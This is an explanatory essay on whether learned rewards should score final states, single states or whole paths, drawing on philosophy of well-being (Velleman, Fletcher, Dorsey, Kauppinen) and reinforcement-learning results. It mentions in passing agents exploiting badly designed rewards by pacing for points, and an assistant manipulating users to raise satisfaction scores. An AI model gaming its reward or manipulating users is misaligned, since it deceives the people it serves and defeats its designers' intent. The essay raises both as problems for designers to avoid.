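# Should a learned reward judge final outcomes or the whole path taken?

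## What is the difference between rewarding an end state, each state and a whole path?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from numerical scores, without being shown the correct actions. It tries something, receives a score, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. Researchers have used the method to build programs that play Go and Atari games, to control robots and, since about 2022, to shape the answers of large language models.

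The score for a board game is easy to write down, with 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, but a scoring rule for a robot that helps around the house is much harder to write. Developers therefore often let a machine infer the rule from human judgements, and then train a system to score highly on this inferred rule, which is called a learned reward. Its designers have to decide whether the reward depends only on how things stand at the end, on how they stand at each moment along the way, or on the whole course of events, including what led to what.

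Philosophers have had a similar debate about what makes a human life good. Some hold that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its moments, while others think that the order of the moments, or the connections between them, also matters. This debate is relevant to learned rewards because a learned reward ought to rank courses of events the way people have reason to rank them. If people have reason to care about order, a reward that ignores order will get some rankings wrong.

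### The basic vocabulary

*Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) starts from five elements. The *agent* makes the decisions, and the *environment* is the system it acts on. A *state* describes the situation at one moment. An *action* is a choice the agent makes in that state, and a *reward* is a number that evaluates the immediate consequence. The environment then moves to a new state and the cycle repeats. The whole sequence of states and actions is a *path*, which technical papers usually call a "trajectory" or "history".

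Training aims at the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards along a path. Often the sum is a discounted one:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Each reward is multiplied by γ once for every step before it arrives. Rewards of 2, 0 and 5 add up to 7 without discounting (γ = 1). With γ = 0.5 they add up to 2 + 0 + 1.25 = 3.25, and with γ = 0 only the first reward counts. Bista illustrates why the sum matters with a drone that serves as a flying mobile-phone mast. Hovering over a crowd earns the most immediate reward, but if the battery is low, leaving to recharge can earn more over the whole mission.

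Where the reward has to come from people, developers train a *reward model*, a model that predicts which behaviour people would rate higher. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure. A person looks at two paths, or two segments of paths, and picks the better one. The model assigns each path a return R and turns the gap between the returns into a probability:

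P(path 1 preferred to path 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

If the two paths have equal returns, the formula gives a 50% probability that path 1 is chosen. That rises to 73% if path 1 is ahead by one point and 88% if it is ahead by two. Training adjusts the model's scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible, so people don't have to assign scores themselves.

In this procedure, the person compares whole paths, but in the standard version R is a sum of scores for single states and actions. Engineers choose this sum before they collect any data, and it is an assumption about what people care about.

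### Three rewards and three lives

The assumption is easier to examine using philosophy's distinction between *momentary well-being*, which is how well a person is doing at a particular time, and *lifetime well-being*, which is how good the person's whole life is for them. Fletcher's *All's Well That Ends Well?* uses this distinction to frame the debate about lives, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* also draws it.

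Three invented lives have four stages each, and we assume that one number captures momentary well-being at each stage. Life A goes 2, 4, 6, 8. Life B goes 8, 6, 4, 2. Life C stays at 8 throughout.

An *end-state reward* depends only on the last state of a path. It gives A and C a score of 8 and B a score of 2. The tie between A and C is odd, because the person in life C was better off at three of the four stages and worse off at none. Those three stages don't affect the score because they came before the last one.

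An *additive state reward* (technically, a Markov reward) scores each state, or each state and action, without regard to what came before, and then sums the scores. If the score is the well-being at each stage, A and B both get 20 and C gets 32. The reward now distinguishes A from C again, but it treats climbing from 2 to 8 the same as sliding from 8 to 2.

A *path-dependent reward* (called non-Markovian in technical papers) may depend on earlier events and their order. One simple example takes the sum, adds a point for each stage that is better than the one before, and subtracts a point for each stage that is worse. That gives A 23, B 17 and C 32. Someone who prefers decline could flip the signs, which would put B ahead of A. The term "path-dependent" only describes what the reward may depend on, and such a reward can be just as wrong as any other.

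| Life | Well-being by stage | End-state reward | Additive reward | Additive reward, γ = 0.9 | Sum with points for rises and falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 8 | 20 | 16.3 | 23 |
| B | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 2 | 20 | 18.1 | 17 |
| C | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 32 | 27.5 | 32 |

In the discounted column, where γ = 0.9, the additive reward is no longer neutral between A and B. It favours B, the life that goes downhill. The same happens at every discount factor below 1, because discounting gives early goods more weight than late ones. Engineers have a mathematical reason to discount, since it keeps the return well defined when a path never ends, as Kaufmann and colleagues note. But discounting also builds in a preference about order, which conflicts with the common reaction Fletcher reports, that the uphill life seems better.

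Formally, the three rewards are nested. An end-state reward is an additive reward that is zero everywhere except in the last state. An additive reward is a path-dependent reward in which each step's reward depends only on the current state. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the general case as a reward at each step that is a function of every observation and action up to that step. So a designer who moves from a path-dependent reward to an additive one, or from an additive one to an end-state one, discards information, which can be sensible because most facts about most paths don't matter.

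How much a reward on single states leaves out also depends on what the state description includes. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes an agent that finds equipment, mines either gold or platinum, and goes to a marketplace, where it receives a reward of 1 if it collected gold and 1.1 if it collected platinum. If the state records only the agent's location, the same final state would need two different rewards, and no end-state or additive reward can get both right. A *reward machine* is a small memory that keeps track of what the agent has done. Adding its contents to the state makes an ordinary reward on single states work again. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) uses a simulated office where the agent has to complete sub-tasks in a set order, so the memory has to record how far through the list the agent is. There are mathematical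 theorems about exactly which preferences over paths a reward on states can express.

In the example of the lives, the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 also don't record whether the person worked for the improvement or got it by luck. A reward that takes only those numbers as input will give an earned rise and a lucky one the same score, however path-dependent it is.

### What people mean by "outcome"

These distinctions don't match neatly with the everyday contrast between judging outcomes and judging paths, because researchers use "outcome" for several different things. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, treats a reward function as a way of ordering whole paths, and then simplifies each path to the outcomes that matter. His examples of outcomes include winning a game and the time taken to reach a goal. The final board position shows who won, but the time taken depends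 on the path, since the goal square looks the same after five steps or fifty. The standard way to reward speed is an additive reward of −1 per step until the agent arrives.

In work on language models, "outcome" often refers to when the score is given. *VeriGate* (2026) defines an outcome reward as a single number for the full path, and adds that it typically depends only on whether the final answer is correct. But a single score at the end can also depend on the whole path, as when a teacher reads every line of a proof and then writes one mark at the bottom.

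### Two reasons to score a step

The same literature contrasts *outcome supervision*, training on a score for the final result only, with *process supervision*, training on scores for the intermediate steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared the two on difficult mathematics problems. For process supervision, they had people label each line of a model's solution as positive, negative or neutral. They offer two quite different kinds of argument for this approach.

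The argument from learning is that step labels give a model more information than a single label on the outcome. If a long solution is only marked "wrong", the mark doesn't show which line went wrong, and working that out is hard (researchers call it the credit-assignment problem). Labels on steps show where the mistake is. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports that a data-analysis model trained with step scores reached 78.73% accuracy on the DABench benchmark, ahead of a model trained with outcome rewards alone, whose reward stopped rising after about 200 training steps. On this argument, step scores matter only as a means to better results, so nothing would be lost if a model could get the same results without them.

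Lightman and colleagues also argue that process supervision rewards reasoning people endorse, while outcome supervision uses results as a proxy for it. This argument is partly about consequences, since they expect such models to be safer, but it also allows that some steps may matter in themselves. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, point out that the contrast applies to any sequence of actions, not just to reasoning, and they worry about an assistant that raises users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them. If the manipulation is wrong, it is wrong whether or not scoring it would speed up training, so this is a moral claim, unlike the argument from credit assignment.

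The same experiment can favor either kind of supervision, depending on what the solutions are for. Uesato and colleagues trained one model to imitate full human-written solutions to grade-school problems, and another only on whether its final answers were right. The models got nearly the same share of final answers wrong, 22.3% and 23.5% respectively. Among solutions with a *correct* final answer, 11.4% of the imitating model's contained a mistaken step, compared with 19.8% for the model trained on answers. These step figures are noisy because the human raters often disagreed. Outcome supervision is the better choice for someone who only wants correct answers, since it needed one to four tokens of labelling per question instead of hundreds. But its higher rate of mistaken steps would matter a great deal in a tutor for children.

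Step scores that exist only to help learning must not change which behaviour is best. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) state in *Agentic In-Context Learning* that training on step rewards is sure to preserve the best final outcomes if and only if, at every point in every history, each action that is best by the step rewards is also best for the outcome. An action is best by the step rewards if it gives the highest total of those rewards from that point on, so a step with a poor score of its own can still be the right one.

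The condition is easy to break. Knox warns against a reward that gives an agent on a grid +1 for every move towards a goal and 0 for every other move, since the agent can collect reward forever by stepping away and back again. His driving example is worse, because a car that earns +1 for each of four stretches of progress and then −1 for a crash finishes on +3, while a car that stays parked finishes on 0. Knox and his co-authors found that seven of nine published reward functions for autonomous driving ranked a drive that crashes halfway above not setting out.

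*Potential-based shaping* is a known fix. Give each square on the grid a potential equal to minus its distance from the goal, and reward the agent with the change in potential at each move. A move towards the goal earns 1 point, a move away now loses 1, and pacing back and forth earns nothing overall. Every path to the goal from a square five moves away earns exactly 5 extra points, however long it is. The extra points therefore can't make a long route score higher than a short one, but they do give the agent early feedback on whether it is getting closer.

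A score for steps that matter in themselves, by contrast, is meant to change the final ranking. If deceiving a user is wrong, a penalty for deception should sometimes rank an honest path above a deceptive one with a slightly better result. A designer can tell the two purposes apart by asking whether it would be a bug if the step scores changed the final ranking. Knox's advice is "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." That is sound for steps that are only a means to an end, but it goes wrong if "outcomes" covers only the last state and people also cared how it was reached.

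So we should ask which facts about a path a learned reward must depend on to judge that path correctly. Philosophers disagree about which facts matter for lives A and B. *Atomists* hold that the amounts of momentary well-being determine lifetime well-being, whatever their order, so for them 20 is the correct score for both lives. *Holists* deny this. Velleman raises the issue in *Well-Being and Time* when he asks, "Is a good life just a string of good years?"

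## Does the order of events change how good a life is?

Velleman thinks the order of events can change how good a life is. In *Well-Being and Time*, first published in 1991, he describes two lives. One starts with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, passes through setbacks in early adulthood, and ends with success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other starts with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends with midlife disasters and a miserable old age. He supposes that each moment in one life is matched by an equally good moment in the other, so the totals are equal, as they are for lives A and B. He thinks most people would still say that the life that improves is better.

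Velleman's argument doesn't require that people who prefer the uphill life be right, only that they could reasonably prefer it. If lifetime well-being were simply a sum, their preference would be a plain mistake, like thinking that 2 + 8 is more than 8 + 2. He also claims that someone could reasonably prefer great joys and sorrows to steady contentment.

He also argues from childhood. If well-being is a sum, each good early year adds to a life's total, and nothing that happens later can remove that contribution. Yet nobody who has read the first chapters of a biography, he says, thinks that its subject has already accumulated fifteen years of well-being. This argument is less convincing than the one about the two lives, because people do say of someone whose adult life went badly that at least they had a happy childhood. We would expect to hear that if early years did count toward the total.

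### Are the totals really equal?

Atomists have usually replied that we say the totals are equal, as instructed, but imagine the uphill life as containing more good. Velleman anticipates this and answers that people who prefer the uphill life say it is better for a life to improve, not that the joys of retirement exceed those of childhood. His answer settles little, because people often can't tell what is driving their judgements.

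*It's Not the Slope that Matters* (Hersch and Weltman, 2024) reports a sharper argument from Fred Feldman, a hedonist (someone who thinks that well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain). If the person living the uphill life notices the trend and enjoys it, her life contains extra pleasure, so the totals weren't equal. If she doesn't, it is hard to see how the trend made her life go better for her. Feldman also suspects that people confuse the pleasure of contemplating such a life with the pleasure of living it. *The Narrative Calculus* (Kauppinen, 2014) discusses another of his suggestions, that people see a kind of beauty in the uphill life. That beauty would be aesthetic value, not a benefit to the person living it.

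Hersch and Weltman are more sympathetic to the intuition. They think people have good reasons for leaning towards the uphill life, but that these reasons concern things that usually come with an upward slope. Their example uses two versions of Benjamin Button, the F. Scott Fitzgerald character who is born old and grows younger. Forwards Button, who ages normally, gets 2 units of well-being in infancy, then 5, 10, 15 and finally 20 in old age. Backwards Button gets the same amounts in reverse order, so both lives total 52.

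Suppose that after two stages Backwards Button could switch to the rest of Forwards Button's life. His total would be 20 + 15 + 10 + 15 + 20 = 80. If Forwards Button made the opposite switch, his total would be 2 + 5 + 10 + 5 + 2 = 24. So anyone partway through a declining life has an excellent reason to want the rest of an improving one, but the reason is that it would give him a higher total. People also want good things ahead of them and bad things behind them. At any given moment an improving life fits that wish better than a declining one, but so does a V-shaped life for someone at the bottom of the V.

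Holists answer with more tightly specified cases. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, compares O. J. Simpson, the football star who ended up in prison, with an invented mirror image, J. O. Nospmis, who goes to prison young and later becomes a celebrated basketball coach and broadcaster. Even if Simpson never thinks about having once been better off, and neither of them has any wish about the shape of their life, Dorsey still finds something good in Nospmis's life that Simpson's lacks. Kauppinen likewise says he would want the uphill life for somebody he cares about, however carefully he keeps the totals equal.

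This somewhat weakens Feldman's dilemma, because only someone already close to hedonism will accept that a trend nobody notices can't matter. Hersch and Weltman are harder to answer. Their explanations work best for a person in the middle of a life, though, and we also compare lives that are over. For those, they ask us to imagine hearing Button's story from someone who has forgotten which direction the events ran in. They are right that we could still say a good deal about how well his life went, but holism only requires that learning the direction would tell us something more.

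### Is improvement good in itself?

If the preference survives, the simplest explanation is that getting better is itself good for a person and getting worse is itself bad. The philosophers Joshua Glasgow and Frances Kamm defend this view. Glasgow's example, which Kauppinen quotes, is a choice between two years. In the first, you start out lonely and unemployed and end up in love and happily employed. In the second, you start with love and work and end with neither. Luck causes the changes in both. Glasgow prefers the first year because, he writes, "It is bad to be worse off than you used to be."

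Michael Slote, whose work Velleman was answering, had a different explanation. He described two politicians, one who gains power after years without it and another who has the same success when young and then loses it permanently. Most of us think the first was more fortunate, and Slote concluded that goods count for more when they come late in life. He also gave the prime of life more weight than childhood or old age.

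Velleman agrees about the politicians but doubts that timing explains it. He imagines one of them behind a veil of ignorance, knowing nothing about his own life, and choosing between ten years of political success in his thirties and ten in his fifties. Velleman suspects that the politician would be indifferent. He would prefer one only if we told him that the early success would come just before a fall and the late success after a slow climb, or, as Velleman puts it, "at the top of a chute or the top of a ladder."

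Dorsey tests both explanations on simpler cases. Someone enjoys a football game on Friday, drinks too much, feels awful on Saturday and only slightly better on Sunday. Someone else drinks too much on Thursday, feels awful on Friday, recovers a little on Saturday and enjoys a game on Sunday. The second weekend improves as it goes on, but Dorsey doesn't think it is better than the first. He then imagines two people who spend their whole lives attached to machines that stimulate pleasure. One person's pleasure steadily rises and the other's steadily falls. He asks, "how could it possibly matter when this pleasure occurs?"

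He also compares two real careers. Jack McKeon won baseball's World Series as a manager in his seventies, while the American football player John Riggins peaked at thirty-three and later became a broadcaster. McKeon's later peak does not seem to be a reason to prefer his life, since each man did very well in a career with its own natural timing.

The verdicts are open to dispute. According to Dorsey, Glasgow accepts that the uphill weekend is better. Fletcher suspects that the pleasure machine example misleads us because neither life contains any pain, and he thinks the same pain does seem worse at the end of life than at the start. Kauppinen, who sides with Dorsey, explains Glasgow's two years by saying that we assume the person wanted love and work all along, which makes one year a story of success and the other a story of failure.

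Kauppinen admits that a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman is harder. One gay man lives through a change from exclusion to acceptance, another lives through the reverse, and neither helps cause the change. The first life still seems preferable. He suggests, speculatively, that a man who identifies with a community may share in its story. This answer is strained, and Harman's case remains some of the best evidence that improvement can matter even when the person who enjoys it did nothing to achieve it.

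Fletcher has a more damaging objection. A life can slope upwards because its end is good or because its beginning is bad. Imagine that you have lost all memory of the first half of your life, and an investigator you hired tells you that it was horrible, so your life as a whole has sloped upwards. Or imagine parents who move from a nice town to a duller one to give their child a slightly worse start. If an upward slope were good for people, you would have some reason to welcome the investigator's news, and the parents would have some reason to move. Fletcher thinks there is no such reason in either case.

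Some arithmetic shows how far this objection reaches. Take a simple improvement view on which every point of well-being gained adds a bonus of k to the value of the life, and every point lost subtracts k. Each change starts from the level before it, so the changes add up to the last level minus the first:

value of life = sum of levels + k × (last level − first level)

With k = 0.5, lives A (2, 4, 6, 8) and B (8, 6, 4, 2) score 23 and 17, as they did with a point for each rise or fall. If A's first stage drops from 2 to 1, the sum falls by 1 and the bonus rises by only 0.5, so the life is worse overall. The same is true for any k below 1. Glasgow suggests this kind of limit, in which the value of the shape is always smaller than the difference between the first and last moments.

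Fletcher calls that restriction ad hoc, because it seems to make shape so weak that the smallest loss of momentary well-being always outweighs it. Under the formula, shape needn't be so weak. If A's last stage falls from 8 to 7, A scores 19 + 2.5 = 21.5 and still beats B, even though B has the higher sum. But the formula does count a bad childhood partly in a life's favor, because the slope term adds back half of what the person lost. Anyone who finds even that absurd has good reason to reject the improvement view.

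### Do endings count for more?

With k = 0.5, the same formula counts the first stage at half weight and the last at one and a half times its weight. Fletcher proposes a view he calls End of Life, which does not reduce the weight of the beginning. On this view, how well someone is doing at the end contributes more to lifetime well-being than how well they are doing at any other point. If the last stage counts double, A scores 28 and B scores 22, and making A's childhood worse can only lower A's score.

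He supports this with cases in which a life is too short to have much of a story. Some children have conditions that kill them very young. It still seems better for their lives to go from worse to better than the reverse, and neither long projects nor a prime of life can explain why, since these children have neither. He also asks when you would choose to have an episode of excruciating pain, if you would immediately forget making the choice. He thinks most of us would avoid having it in the final moments of life, although pain then has no after-effects. And if two strangers are in equal pain and you have one dose of painkiller, he thinks learning that one of them is dying should break the tie.

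Dorsey would presumably reject the verdict about short lives. He imagines people who come into existence on a Friday and vanish on Sunday, and he thinks the order of their good and bad days makes no difference to how good their lives are. At that point, the two sides have little more than their differing reactions to very short lives to argue from.

Fletcher's view also has the uncomfortable implication that living longer can make a life worse even when the extra time is good. Suppose life A continued for a fifth stage at level 3, which is low but still good. If the last stage counts double, the score drops from 28 to 26, so the person would have been better off dying at the peak. Fletcher accepts this, pointing out that some people do want to die before they decline, even if the remaining time would be mildly pleasant. He could avoid the implication by making the extra weight so small that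 it only breaks ties, but he rejects that for the same reason he rejected Glasgow's restriction.

A bigger difficulty is deciding how long an ending lasts. Fletcher suggests that it may be as short as a person's last hours of conscious experience. On that view, a life that improves for seventy years ends badly if its last afternoon is agonising, and a few peaceful hours are enough to give a long decline a good ending. But the original preference for the uphill life was surely about how a life goes over decades.

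He also appeals to novels, where a bad ending does more harm than a bad middle. Feldman suspects that such comparisons lead us to judge lives as works of art. Fletcher answers that people can tell a good story from a good life, because they love tragedies but don't want to live them. People's memories may also give endings more weight than they deserve, which would explain some of these reactions without justifying them.

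### Redeemed or only offset

Velleman's other cases in *Well-Being and Time* compare lives with the same levels of well-being in the same order, so slopes and endings can't explain why one is better. In one life, you have ten troubled years of marriage, divorce, and immediately remarry happily. In another, you have ten equally troubled years, and then the same marriage becomes happy. You regard the bad decade as a dead loss in the first life, but as the foundation of your happiness in the second. Velleman thinks the second life can be better. On some assumptions, no additive reward can express that preference.

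He treats Slote's politician in the same way. Suppose the politician's years of struggle end either with an election victory or with a lottery win that lets him retire young, and both leave him equally well off. The victory rewards his efforts and makes them a good investment, while the lottery win makes them unnecessary.

His third example is the common belief that we should learn from our misfortunes. If a life were worth the sum of its moments, a lesson learned from a tragedy would be worth no more than an equally good lesson from anywhere else. Someone urged to learn from a tragedy could fairly reply, "No, I think I'll read a book instead." The tragedy's usefulness as a means to the lesson can't explain why that lesson would be worth more, because a means adds no value beyond that of its end. If it did, we ought to pursue everything by the longest possible route. Velleman concludes that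 learning from a misfortune redeems it by changing its place in the person's life, whereas a lesson from elsewhere offsets it.

Velleman's preference for the life in which the first marriage succeeds doesn't depend on counting unsatisfied desires. The person who divorces gives up the wish to make that marriage succeed, and this might seem to explain the preference. To test this, Velleman supposes that you had an equally strong wish throughout to start again with someone else, but never acted on it. Each ending now satisfies one wish and frustrates the other, and he still prefers the life in which the effort succeeded. Critics will see this as the mistake of honouring sunk costs.

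These cases commit Velleman to a stronger claim than the two slopes did. If order mattered only because some periods carry more weight, a happy enough childhood could always make up for a ruined middle age. He thinks some turns in a life may be impossible to make up for in this way. He also thinks we can't calculate the value of a life from its levels of well-being, even if we list them in order. He compares this with justice. Some people judge a distribution of goods by the sizes of the shares, but others also consider who deserves what, which we can't work out from the sizes alone.

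So what kinds of connection matter? Dorsey proposes the ones that tie events into long-term projects, such as a career in sport, and he treats an upward slope as a sign that such projects have succeeded. It is an imperfect sign, which is why Riggins can peak early and lose nothing. Kauppinen goes further and offers a formula for the narrative value of an event:

narrative value = contribution to the person's goals × value of those goals × how far the person deserves success

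Suppose a lost election campaign contributes 0.5 to later success, the goal is worth 10, and the politician's desert is 0.8. Multiplying these makes the campaign worth 4. If it had contributed nothing to later success, it would be worth 0. Including the goal's worth keeps a lifetime of counting blades of grass from scoring well. Including desert means that a rice farmer gets little credit for his harvest if ducks scattered the seed and rain watered it while he was away with a neighbour's spouse. Kauppinen offers the formula as a rough guide and admits there is no procedure for finding the numbers.

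In *Do Good Lives Make Good Stories?*, Berg doubts that narrative structure makes lives good, and describes three lives that don't have much of an arc but sees nothing wrong with them. Sasha reads about Albania for years, loses interest, and uses a free trip to go to Argentina instead. Tasha, a talented amateur bowler, could turn professional but might reasonably prefer to keep her job and her old team. Crystal moves through many jobs, hobbies and relationships because she wants to try everything once, and she is generally happy.

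She adapts a dilemma from John Christman's work on personal identity. If a good life needs consistent themes and completed goals, many good lives don't meet the requirement. If any causal connection between events is enough, practically every life meets it, and we need something else, such as pleasure or success, to explain why some lives are better than others.

Narrativists can reply that they treat narrative as one good among several, so Crystal's variety may make up for what her life lacks as a narrative. Kauppinen also denies that a life needs a single goal, or that people need to think of their lives as stories. He cares whether their efforts led anywhere. Berg's examples are strong evidence against advising people to arrange their lives like novels, but they are weaker against the example of the two marriages. She notes that a couple who stay together may gain wisdom, which is valuable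 in any case. Velleman's stipulation already covers that, since any benefit of wisdom at a given moment has to be equal in both lives. Berg is not an atomist either. She thinks a full judgement of a life needs some kind of holistic evaluation, but with a broader idea of which connections count.

Ben Bradley, another critic, contends that judgements about narrative are aesthetic. Kauppinen replies that a life that goes from one peak to the next would make a dull story, but other things being equal we would be better off without episodes of failure and hardship. So he doesn't mean a better story in the literary sense.

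### When is the person better off?

Velleman argues that even if the redeemed marriage makes for a better life, there is no time at which the person is better off because of it. He thinks well-being at a moment depends on the facts of that moment. If someone grows up in hardship and his hopes later come true, we don't say that his youth wasn't so bad after all.

Velleman argues that well-being at a time and well-being over time are separate, and that we can't calculate either one from the other. He compares this to how we value food. Two egg rolls on a plate are worth less than twice as much as one, while an egg roll with plum sauce is worth more than the egg roll and the sauce separately. Likewise, when we judge how well someone is doing at a moment, we leave out how that moment interacts with the rest of their life, so we can't expect these judgements to add up to the value of the whole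 life.

We also can't divide the value of a whole life among its moments. Velleman thinks a person has real interests both from the point of view of each moment and from the point of view of their life as a whole. Fletcher notes a criticism from Stephen Campbell, who doubts that something can be good for a person without being good for them at any time. Velleman would reply that it is good for them as someone with a whole life, which is as real a way of being a person as living from moment to moment.

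That reply has strange results for animals. Velleman assumes that a cow can't conceive of itself as lasting through time, so it can't care which sequence of moments it gets. He also doubts that something can be good in itself for a creature that can't care about it. He concludes that a cow can do well or badly at a moment, but that its good and bad moments don't add up to anything, "not even to zero." He therefore thinks that death can't harm a cow.

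It also seems to follow that ten days of pain are no worse for a cow than one, which is very hard to believe. Kauppinen is more moderate. He accepts that an animal's satisfactions add up, but sees no reason why a dog should be better off with its bad years first. Fletcher disagrees. He compares a vet who gives painful vaccinations, which the dog forgets at once, and painless euthanasia with one who gives painless vaccinations and painful euthanasia. He thinks an owner has some reason to choose the first vet.

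Dorsey, Kauppinen and Douglas Portmore avoid Campbell's question by placing the extra value in the moments themselves. Dorsey's example is the Heisman Trophy, an award for the best player in American college football. He thinks winning it does you more good at the time if you worked for years to get it than if you won it by accident. It also does you more good if it leads to further success than if it comes before a disgrace, as it did for Simpson. Portmore stresses sacrifice. In one of his cases, retold by Kauppinen, two athletes train equally hard for the Olympics, but one loves training and the other would rather be with his family. A medal is worth more to the second because he gave up more for it.

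This lets holists still calculate a life's value by adding up the value of its parts. If the troubled decade scores 3 and the happy years after it score 8, both marriages total 11. Velleman adds value to the second life that belongs to no particular time. Dorsey could instead raise its troubled decade from 3 to 4, because the struggles helped bring about the later happiness, for a total of 12. He points out that the two methods can rank lives identically, so someone choosing between lives doesn't need to decide which method is right.

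Bradley raises two objections to the idea that later events can change the value of past moments. The first is that the value something has in itself can depend only on its own features, which would exclude later events. Kauppinen replies that a moment's relations to other events can be among the basic facts that make it good. Bradley's second objection is that the choice that gives someone the best future may not give them the best whole life. Suppose Don has been married to Betty for twenty years, and after many struggles they are fairly happy. Leaving her for someone else would give him a slightly better future, but staying would make his life as a whole better by making the past twenty years worth more.

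Kauppinen answers that the balance depends partly on how closely Don is connected to his past self and how much he cares about his life as a whole. He accepts that, as a result, the prudent choice can change merely because time has passed. To make the concern for the whole life more plausible, he imagines a Martin Luther King who in 1966 cashes in on his fame with a tasteless theme park that undermines the civil rights movement. This imagined King's last years are more pleasant than the real King's were, but his life as a whole is arguably worse.

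Hersch and Weltman object that views like Kauppinen's leave too much to luck, because they make how well you are doing today depend on whether your work succeeds years from now. They think an atomist can account for the value of completed projects within the moments of a life, without letting later events change how good earlier moments were. Kauppinen's desert factor reduces the role of luck but doesn't remove it, and he thinks we are vulnerable to fate in this way.

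### What a judge of lives would have to know

These positions differ on which facts someone needs to compare two lives. In the table, lives are judged by their value as a whole, and the levels of momentary well-being exclude any effect of later events.

| Position | What the judge must know | Lives A and B | The two marriages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomism | Levels of well-being | Equal | Equal |
| Late goods or endings count for more | Levels and when they occur | A is better | Equal |
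| Improvement is good in itself | Levels and the changes between them | A is better | Equal |
| Narrative relations matter | What happened and how the events were connected | The numbers don't settle it | The redeemed marriage is better |

The judge needs the least information under atomism, where a list of well-being levels in any order is enough. Those levels must still be measured properly, including any pleasure a person takes in looking back. If late goods count for more, the judge also needs to know when each level occurred, though on Fletcher's view it is enough to know which came last. On the improvement view, the judge needs to know how the levels changed. If gains and losses count equally, the total and the first and last levels are enough. If a loss does more harm than an equal gain does good, the judge needs every rise and fall.

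For Velleman, the judge also has to know that the election was a reward for the struggle, or that the second marriage owed nothing to the first. In Dorsey's version, the judge only adds up the levels in the end, but has to know about the connections between events to work out what those levels are. Some of these connections are to later events, so a judge who scored each year as it ended would have to go back and change the scores.

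## Can a reward on single states express a preference about paths?

An additive reward can express some preferences about the order of events but not others, and computer scientists have worked out which ones. They started from the *reward hypothesis*, which Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004. According to Sutton, everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. If he is right, anyone who shares Velleman's preference for the redeemed marriage should be able to express it as a sum of rewards.

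In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) found five conditions that a preference must meet for such a sum to exist. The first four are standard in economics and have nothing to do with time, so only the fifth matters for lives and paths.

### Four axioms about gambles

An agent rarely knows for certain which path its actions will lead to, so the axioms cover gambles over paths as well as paths. A ≿ B means that A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B means that they are equally good. The expression pA + (1−p)C stands for a gamble that gives A with probability p and otherwise C. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed these axioms in the 1940s:

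- *Completeness*: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- *Independence*: A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≿ pB + (1−p)C, for every p above 0 and below 1. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate.
- *Continuity*: if A ≿ B ≿ C, there is some probability p at which pA + (1−p)C ~ B.

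Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference meets all four axioms exactly when we can give every path a number, its utility u, so that the preferred gamble always has the higher expected utility.

People can reasonably reject some of these axioms. Velleman suspects that nothing can make up for certain turns in a life. Someone who therefore refuses any risk of a ruined middle age, however small the risk and whatever the prize, violates the continuity axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for *lexicographic* rewards, where a second reward counts only when two options tie on the first. These rewards suit preferences like this one.

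But a holist can accept all four axioms and still hold that the order of events matters. The axioms allow each whole path to have any utility, and they don't require that utility to be derived from the path's parts. The redeemed marriage can have a utility of 12 and the replaced one 11.

### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues call their new axiom *temporal γ-indifference*. Let t be a single step, meaning one observation and one action, and let t·A be that step followed by A. The axiom requires that for every step t there is a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B:

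1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A

For example, suppose γ(t) is 1 and both gambles are coin tosses, where t is a dull train journey, A is a week in Rome and B is a week at a trade fair. In the first gamble, heads means the train journey and then Rome, while tails means the trade fair with no journey. In the second, heads means the train journey and then the trade fair, while tails means Rome with no journey. Each gamble gives you a half chance of Rome, a half chance of the fair and a half chance of the journey, so the axiom requires you to be indifferent between them. But if you think the journey would spoil Rome and make no difference to the fair, you will prefer the second gamble.

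In terms of utilities, the axiom becomes:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

So a step can shrink the gap in value between two futures, but it shrinks every such gap by the same factor. If Rome is worth 10 and the fair 4, the gap is 6. After a step with γ(t) = 0.9 the gap is 5.4, and after a step with γ(t) = 0 there is no gap, because nothing that comes later counts. Whatever step comes first, the better future is still at least as good as the other one.

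Their main theorem is that a preference meets all five axioms exactly when there is a reward r(t) for each step such that, for every step t and every path h that could follow it:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The formula follows from the axiom if we let B be the empty path, which has utility 0. The equation for the gap then gives u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A), and we call u(t) the reward r(t). Applying this at each later step turns the utility of the whole path into a discounted sum of rewards. This sum is slightly more general than the usual one because the discount may differ from step to step. Bowling and colleagues also published a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

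### Ignoring the past

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had earlier used a condition that is easier to grasp, which they call *memorylessness*:

A ≿ B exactly when t·A ≿ t·B

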